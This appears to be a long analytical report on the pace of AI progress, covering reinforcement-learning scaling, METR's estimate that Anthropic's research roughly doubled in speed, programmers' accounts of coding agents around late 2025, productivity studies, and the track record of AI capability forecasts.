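Developers used very little compute for reinforcement learning before 2024, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. DeepSeek later reported using about 147,000 chip-hours for R1's extra training, roughly 5% of what it used to train the underlying model. In July 2025, xAI said Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as its pretraining.

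The case for a one-time catch-up follows from those shares. Suppose that reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, while pretraining compute grows fivefold a year. The two would be equal after about ten months. After that, if total compute keeps growing fivefold a year, reinforcement learning can't grow faster than that without taking compute from pretraining. Its compute would go from three tenfold increases a year to 0.7, and if each tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability, its yearly contribution would fall in proportion. Capability would grow faster for a while, then return to its old rate of growth from a higher level.

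Diminishing returns strengthen this argument. In October 2025, Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that it took about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that when models had hundreds of attempts at each problem, the pretrained models solved at least as many problems as the versions with reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, which would limit the total gain. But *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained for much longer and found kinds of puzzle that the trained model solved and the pretrained model never did.

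A lasting increase in the rate of progress remains possible because the limit on gains from reinforcement learning can rise. A better pretrained model succeeds at harder tasks often enough to learn from them, and developers can build new tasks and improve the algorithms. Every later increase in scale would then improve performance more than it would have without reinforcement learning.

In August 2025, the evidence favoured the catch-up explanation. At the start of the year, Greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour time horizons by then. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours on the tasks METR used at the time. Several much larger training runs had also finished, but Greenblatt saw no very large jump. The data seemed consistent with a single bump at o3 followed by progress near the historical rate. Greenblatt expected time horizons to double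 about every 170 days for the next two years, only slightly faster than METR's long-run figure of 196 days.

The 2026 data give two different doubling times for time horizons, depending on how one reads them. GPT-5's time horizon was later measured at 214 minutes on METR's revised tasks. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, about 470 days after GPT-5's release. That increase equals 2.9 doublings, or one every 161 days, close to Greenblatt's forecast. However, this calculation combines results from two sets of tasks. METR's own estimate of about 110 days per doubling avoids this problem and shows no return to the earlier rate.

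Anthropic's internal index has risen faster since October 2025, which is further evidence against a pure catch-up. The earlier period in that comparison already includes the first reasoning models, so if their gains were temporary and nothing else had changed, the index should have slowed. Reinforcement learning may still have given a temporary boost that ended around the time another source of progress began to help. No public data separate the two, so the 2026 results are stronger evidence for a lasting period of faster growth than for any single explanation of it.

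### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to measure AI's help with AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

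METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, but this applies only to well-specified tasks. The main published evidence is that Anthropic's capabilities index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth and make the acceleration partly an artefact. Alternatively, its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 would be too low for Anthropic.

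Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz points out that these models are evidence against a single step up at Mythos, and adding recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz says Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the rate of progress has doubled, that would mean it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. AI-assisted research is therefore a weaker explanation for the models that programmers noticed in November 2025 than for those of 2026.

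Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers. Publishing it might not settle the matter, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

Anthropic's own published account was more cautious. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

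### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall rate of progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, which let a developer get more out of the same compute. If methods had supplied half of earlier progress and compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If methods had supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

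Better methods in turn require both labour and experiments, and experiments use compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of improvement = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute grows as before, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra's range is four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra's guess for the present is about ten times. That is equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day, and is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally reported. The result depends heavily on weighting labour and compute equally. If labour's exponent were 0.7, tripling the rate would take only 4.8 times the labour.

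Thomas Kwa used the same type of formula in a July note published by METR (2026), starting from a report that Anthropic was producing eight times as much code. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time, total output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions. A reader replied that easier coding may just let a team test more ideas while it finds good ones about as often as before, in which case the amount of code would be a poor measure of progress.

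### Google's contrary finding

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research overall, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's October article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and more investment by the organisation.

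In an interview on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Here the term means AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. This doesn't strictly contradict the October report, because AI's help might have kept the index rising at its old rate if new ideas were becoming harder to find. But an index with uncertainty intervals would be much better evidence than an unquantified remark in an interview.

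Google's result could also reflect a real difference between companies. Anthropic may use agents more heavily, or its index may favor the skills it trains its models in. Neither company's models can replace its researchers. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that AI cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

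### Why the old trends may stop being a guide

Extending a straight trend line means assuming that the inputs to progress will keep growing as they have. That was a fair assumption while the main inputs were computing power and human staff. If AI adds to research effort, the rate of progress depends on how capable AI already is, and progress can speed up without any new invention or extra spending.

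If a capability index rises 10 points in a year and each 10-point gain makes research 1.5 times as productive, the time needed for later gains depends on how much harder each one is than the last. The table gives the months needed for each successive 10-point gain.

| Difficulty of each further 10 points | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
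| 1.5 times harder | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Twice as hard | 12 | 16 | 21 | 28 | 38 |

The first row covers 50 points in 31 months, and its formula would reach any level within 36 months, which suggests that it must eventually stop holding. In the second row, AI contributes more every year, but the trend stays perfectly straight. The first interval is twelve months in all three rows, so a forecaster who had only that interval could not tell them apart.

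*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces more capable models. Davidson thinks the assessment of Anthropic shows that the supply of labour grows much faster with capability than he had believed. The assessment is weaker evidence that the whole loop will speed up once AI does all the research, because either of the later steps could still fail.

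Experiments are the most likely obstacle to faster progress. Researchers still have to test their ideas, and a large training run takes weeks however quickly an agent wrote the code. If a fifth of a project's time is waiting that AI can't shorten, doing everything else ten times faster makes the project only 3.6 times faster, and no amount of help could make it more than five times faster. Some methods may also work only in very large models, so researchers couldn't discover them with small experiments.

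On the strictest version of this view, extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute also speeds up. As Davidson argues, a doubling of progress without faster growth in compute would be strong evidence against that version. The evidence would be weaker if part of the doubling came from reinforcement learning being an unusually productive field. A bottleneck could still take effect later. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how far ahead it extended.

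The expected slowdown in the growth of training compute would be a useful test of whether AI labour can substitute for experiments. If it can, better methods should make up for some of the lost growth. Otherwise, capability gains should slow along with compute growth, even at companies whose agents write nearly all the code.

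## Why programmers felt a turning point in late 2025

Claude Opus 4.5 scored close to METR's existing trend, yet many programmers say their work changed in the weeks around its release. They were judging whether an agent was worth using on their own projects, which METR's tasks don't measure. Most of them also described the change weeks or months later, so the dates they give need checking.

### What programmers wrote, and when

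Karpathy's change of mind is the best documented. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that this would be the "decade of agents" rather than the year of agents. He meant agents that were something like an employee or an intern, and said that by this standard they "just don't work", because they lacked intelligence, couldn't operate a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. Yet he also called Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, extremely impressive and said he used them daily. Willison (2025), who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before, immediately noticed how demanding Karpathy's definition was.

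In late December Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports his January estimate that he did about 80% of his coding by hand and left 20% to agents in November, and that the shares were reversed in December. In February he said that agents basically didn't work before December, though by his own estimate he was already leaving about a fifth of his coding to them in November.

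Willison changed his mind about Claude Opus 4.5. He tried the model on the weekend before its release, and it did most of the work on a new version of one of his software libraries, changing 39 files in two days. His access ended on the Sunday evening with some work unfinished, so he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Willison (2025) wrote in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* that he "kept on working at the same pace". He admitted that he no longer had tasks hard enough to tell the two models apart. Six weeks later, on 4 January, Willison (2026) described Opus 4.5 as part of an inflection point that had opened up much harder problems. The most likely explanation for the change is that he had tried harder problems in the meantime.

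Willison (2026) also collected other people's accounts. The writer Paul Ford said that Claude Code suddenly got much better in November. Max Woolf, a sceptic about coding agents, came to think that Opus 4.5 and its successors were an order of magnitude better than models released just months earlier. Adam Tornhill, whom Fowler quotes, wrote code by hand for the last time in late 2025, though he didn't realise then that it would be the last time.

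Other programmers noticed no single break. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a post on the website of the consultant John D. Cook, describes great improvements in the summer of 2025 and again in December and January. It estimates that AI's share of the author's coding effort had risen from 20% in August to about 60%. The programmer James Bennett, in *Let's talk about LLMs* (April 2026), reported little gain. He builds database-backed websites, and software could already generate the skeleton of such a site twenty years ago. *Real AI inflection points alter system architecture* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Willison was counting three inflection points in twelve months. If they come that often, they look more like the usual pace of progress than a break from it.

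### Which models they were describing

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, though Willison's January note and Fowler's article both date it to November. Fowler quotes Willison's note and probably took the date from it, so their accounts are not independent. The table lists the main releases with the scores their developers reported on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software.

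| Release date (2025) | Model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% |
| 12 November | GPT-5.1 | 76.3% |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% |
| 19 November | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 | 80.0% |

Five major models came out within 30 days, so programmers who were busy with other work until Christmas encountered all of them at once. But the models' scores differ by less than five percentage points, which is weak evidence of a new era.

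Models did get much better at finding information in long conversations, which matters for long tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) describes a test in which eight similar requests are hidden in a long conversation and the model must reproduce the answer to one of them. On conversations of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.1 scored 29.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 77.0%. An agent that works for an hour builds up a long record and must find things in it, so users may have noticed this improvement more than the small gain in coding scores. However, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 at a higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.1. The improvement also can't explain what people experienced in November, before GPT-5.2 was released.

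### When checking costs less than doing the work

A simple calculation shows why a modest improvement can change a programmer's habits. Suppose a job takes W minutes by hand, and that instructing an agent and checking its work takes C minutes. The result is good enough with probability p, and otherwise the programmer does the whole job by hand:

expected time with the agent = C + (1 − p) × W

The agent saves time only if p is greater than C ÷ W. On a one-hour job that needs 30 minutes of instructing and checking, the agent must succeed more than half the time. The table shows the average minutes saved on such a job, with a second row for a programmer who needs only 15 minutes to instruct and check.

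| Chance of a good result | 40% | 50% | 63% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved with 30 minutes of instructing and checking | −6 | 0 | 8 | 18 | 24 |
| Saved with 15 minutes | 9 | 15 | 23 | 33 | 39 |

Ord's constant-rate formula implied that moving from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 would raise the success rate on some long tasks from 50% to 63%. In the first row, that increase turns a tool that saves no time into one that saves eight minutes an hour. Checking less saves another 15 minutes, so growing trust in the model can save more time than its extra successes.

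Karpathy's and Willison's accounts both fit the idea that agents crossed a threshold. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, an AI-edited transcript of a talk, Karpathy (2026) recalls asking for more and more in December until he couldn't remember his last correction. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) says that agents went from "often-work to mostly-work", so he no longer spent most of his time fixing their mistakes.

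It is unclear whether programmers should check agents' work less. In January Karpathy still advised them to watch agents "like a hawk" on code that matters, because the models made subtle conceptual errors. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared automatic test results with the judgement of software maintainers. The share of agents' changes that maintainers would have accepted was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Maintainers also accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, and METR adjusted the scores for that.

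Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues that METR's acceptance rates show no improvement since early 2025. A flat line fitted to the other models' results predicted each model's result better than a rising line did, with an error of 0.0100 against 0.0129. METR had called its own evidence on the rate of improvement shaky, so this is better read as a failure to detect progress than as proof that there was none. The newest model in the data was Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison can't test the claims about November, but it does count against claims of similar leaps made earlier in 2025.

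The required success rate also depends on the project. Addy Osmani suggests in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* (2026) that Karpathy's reversal may apply more to new or personal projects than to existing software. Several of the enthusiastic accounts concern such work. Ford revived side projects that had sat in folders for a decade, and Willison later retired quite a few of the programs he had started over the holidays. A mistake in a personal project does little harm, so C is small and an agent is worth using early. Someone who maintains a payment system has to check far more, and could reasonably have seen no turning point in the same month.

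### Scaffolds, prices, holidays and imitation

Fowler credits the combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code rather than the model alone. Willison says OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 training their models on coding tasks whose results could be checked, especially for use with their own scaffolds. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to discard less important parts of its record when the record became too long to read at once. According to OpenAI, this let the model finish tasks on which earlier models had run out of room. But Claude Code was nine months old by November and already summarised its own record, so the scaffold can help explain why agents were good by then, but not why the change came that month.

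Anthropic also priced Opus 4.5, its best model, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a third of the previous Opus price. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* reports that the company removed the special limits on Opus and let some subscribers use it about as much as they could previously use Sonnet. Subscribers who had rationed Opus could now use it all day, so they would have experienced a jump in quality even if the best available model had improved only a little.

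The holidays then gave programmers time to find out what the new models could do. "I was on a break, so I had more time," Karpathy said of December, and he thought many others did too. Willison recalls that a lot of programmers used the break to try the agents, and that some, himself included, got overexcited. The extra time helps explain why Willison and Karpathy were so much more impressed in January than before the break, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Ford dates the improvement to November.

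There is less evidence that programmers copied one another. An open-source personal assistant now called OpenClaw began on the day of Opus 4.5's release and was famous by February. Willison reports that so many people in Silicon Valley bought Mac Minis for such assistants that local shops began to run short, which looks like a fashion. Karpathy had described his failure to get more from the new tools as a "skill issue", a remark likely to make other programmers worry about falling behind. But people would also have bought the same tools if each had independently found them useful. Telling these explanations apart would require data on who started using agents after their colleagues did.

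### How well programmers judge their own speed

METR's 2025 trial is the main reason to doubt programmers' estimates of how much AI helps them. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

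The trial ran from February to June 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the models of that winter. The misjudgement is more relevant, because people are still poor at guessing how long a job would have taken another way. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that Karpathy said in February 2026 that an agent had taken 30 minutes over a job that would have taken a weekend three months earlier. He could observe the 30 minutes, but the weekend is a guess. His figures on who writes his code are more reliable, since he could see whether he or an agent was writing it. He also said that the main effect was that he could attempt more things, rather than that he worked faster.

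METR (2026) began a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned for the second study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The results suggest a speedup, but both later confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back certain tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

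This kind of selection hides part of the benefit. Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the others, so the average saving is 25%. If developers keep half of the tasks that AI would speed up out of the study, the measured saving is only 17%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but calls them very weak evidence about the size of the speedup.

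The study had other problems. Some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while waiting, so the hours they recorded for each task were unreliable. Others said the quality of their work differed with and without AI. The estimates also pool work from different months, so they can't show whether anything changed in November. The developers' reluctance to give up AI suggests that they valued it, though METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some of them from taking part.

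Bennett objects more broadly that defenders of AI coding answer each disappointing study by saying the newest models are different, and that they were wrong when they said this about earlier models. But if each kind of work has its own threshold, people who announced a breakthrough in 2024 may have been right about their own easier tasks. This reply would be more convincing if its supporters could predict which kind of work will cross its threshold next.

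### What the records of use show

Willison reproduces a record that doesn't rely on anyone's memory, the public coding history of Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke. It shows 1,658 contributions in a year, sparse until November and much denser from December to February. This matches programmers' accounts well, but it is one person's record, and Willison picked it because it matched. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in January 2026 that agents had written all his code for more than two months. That also dates the change to November, though as the product's creator he is not a typical user.

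Broader measures show heavy use but show less clearly when it rose. In February 2026 METR put Claude Code's share of commits (saved sets of changes, of any size) on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, at about 4%, but a single figure can't show whether the share had jumped. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's annualised revenue reached $1 billion in November 2025 and passed $2.5 billion by mid-February, more than doubling since the start of 2026. That is consistent with a surge of new use after the holidays. But revenue had grown from almost nothing to $1 billion in the six months to November, so it was already rising very fast before people began to talk about a turning point.

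Records of output have similar limits. Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex, using three AI models to estimate how long each change would take an experienced engineer without AI. By that estimate, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of working days. METR analysed an eightfold increase in merged code at Anthropic between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026. That comparison can't show whether the increase came in one month or over a year. OpenAI and Anthropic also build the agents, so one would expect the largest effects there.

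### Capability and adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people often confuse what AI can do with how far it has spread. Developers first have to turn a better model into a useful product. Then individuals have to learn to use it, and finally organisations have to change their procedures to benefit from it. The last stage is usually the slowest. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. On this view, rapid gains in capability needn't bring equally rapid economic change.

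Evidence from software companies in 2026 partly supports them. In a report quoted by Bennett, CircleCI, whose service tests and releases software, found that most teams delivered little or no more work than before. The success rate for merging changes into a project's main version fell to 70.8%, the lowest in more than five years and below the 90% that CircleCI recommends. These figures don't prove that AI caused the failures. Bennett quoted them in April, so they cover at most a few months of work with the new models.

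Bennett argues that the gains are small because coding is a small part of the job. The computer scientist Fred Brooks advised managers to allot five-sixths of a software project's time to other work, such as design and testing. If that split is right, an agent that wrote all the code instantly would make the project only 1.2 times as fast. A programmer could let an agent write nearly all the code and feel that everything had changed, but still deliver the finished product only slightly faster.

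Individual programmers adopted agents much faster than the comparison with electric motors would suggest. They could start on their own computers without anyone's permission and quickly test whether the code worked. Karpathy guessed in January that at least a tenth of engineers were going through the same change as him. He also thought the models' intelligence was well ahead of the tools and company procedures around them, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

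Slow adoption can lead to a sudden change later. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* quotes Karpathy's feeling in December that he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined what had become available "over the last ~year". When people use only part of what their tools can do, unused capability builds up, and a price cut or two free weeks can quickly lead them to use more of it. Usage then rises by more than the latest model improvements would explain, as seems to have happened that winter.

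## How past forecasts of AI capability turned out

Since 2021, most forecasters who gave dates have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, especially in mathematics, while people who predicted quick changes to jobs have mostly been too early.

### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast that anyone can check needs a dated question, a probability or range, and a resolution rule for deciding the answer. Suppose someone gives an 8% chance that an AI will win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People could still argue about whether to count an AI finished after the problems appeared, or one whose answers were only partly correct. A comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* settles both points by counting only an AI built before 15 July 2025 that, according to a credible public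 announcement, answers enough of that year's problems fully correctly to earn gold.

For a yes-or-no question, a common penalty is the Brier score, here applied to people instead of models:

penalty = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A person who believes the chance is 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21 for forecasting 70% and 0.30 for forecasting 100%, so the rule rewards honesty. Always forecasting 50% gives a penalty of 0.25.

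Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a survey of 421 people by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' official risk level for cybersecurity during 2025, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three events happened. The average squared error of these forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but three questions about one company are too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

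When the answer is a quantity, forecasters give a range or a probability distribution. An 80% range should contain the result four times out of five. Anyone can achieve that with very wide ranges, so good scoring rules also reward narrow ones.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score any AI would have reached on four benchmarks by each June from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. One of the benchmarks, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results.

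| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH record was 6.9% when the contest opened, and participants didn't expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly high. Both the MATH and MMLU results fell in the far tails of the predicted distributions.

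Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution participants could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU miss but doesn't explain the MATH miss. Steinhardt had also paid a well-regarded group, Samotsvety, for a MATH forecast without such limits, and the group gave roughly a three-in-four chance that the record would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

The 50.3% came from Google's model Minerva, which was published on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the record at closing would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. This is a good reason not to read much into a single resolution date, although Minerva's score would still have made the forecasts look too low a year later.

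The next round of forecasts was more accurate. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that the MATH record for June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the forecast he had published in July 2022, and that the MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's participants again forecast far too low on MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given 74.2%.

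Steinhardt also checked the reasons behind his forecast. He had listed likely improvements, such as larger models and better use of written reasoning, and most of them happened, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more text. The contest rules again affected the result, because they banned calculators. Within weeks, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3%. If that score had counted, his forecast would have looked much too low.

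### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It received answers from 2,778 of them in October 2023, up from about 700 in 2022. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. A shift of 13 years in 14 months suggests that such dates aren't precise enough to plan by.

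The 2023 respondents also expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median of about 2054. The date had moved slightly later even though OpenAI had released its first reasoning model between the two surveys, but the surveys had different respondents.

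OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026. The median forecast from less than two years earlier was 28 years too late. *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) describes the announcement and the questions about how OpenAI found the proof.

A median date doesn't show how likely the researchers thought a solution was by 2026. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks for probabilities at fixed dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted in August and September 2025, a year before the event, the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem,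 or substantially help to, by 2040. If they thought AI was equally likely to succeed in each year that it hadn't already done so, 60% by 2040 implies about 6% for the first year.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what later happened.

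| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. So these forecasters didn't expect slow progress in every technology.

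In their first MATH forecasts, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. When they made those forecasts, Minerva had already scored 50% or was about to. The experts seem to have known of the result in time for their own forecasts, so at least part of their advantage over the superforecasters came from following the news.

### A group that expected fast progress

The 421 people in the AI Digest survey were much more accurate about benchmarks. They made their forecasts mostly in the final weeks of 2024 or soon after, and predicted results for the end of 2025.

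| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, then 72% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
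| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Participants found the survey mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, so they were unusually interested in AI. They were also unusually inclined to expect rapid change, as half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But the participants who expected this were no more accurate than the others.

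The revenue forecasts were too low for two reasons. The survey's starting figure was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct figure, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

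### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, before joining OpenAI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) credit it with predicting written step-by-step reasoning, models that use more computation while answering, export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. They admit it got many things wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. Both assessments come from people who worked on *AI 2027*, its sequel, and a story without probabilities is hard to score. But the predictions were specific, and Kokotajlo made them more than a year before ChatGPT.

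*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it makes many numerical predictions. It describes AI taking over the programming work of AI companies and soon becoming far more capable than people. The writers chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year. Their median dates were later because they spread some of the probability over many later years.

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland grade the scenario by comparing the pace of actual progress with the pace it predicted. If the scenario allows 12 months for a change and the change takes 16, the pace is 75%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found an overall pace of about 65%. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction,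 at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Time horizons kept pace with the model behind the scenario, but grew at two-thirds of the pace of the published graph, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Giving each prediction equal weight would have raised the overall mean to 75%. In July 2026 they added a preliminary figure of 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. However, the update dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had gone badly, so the increase alone doesn't show that progress sped up.

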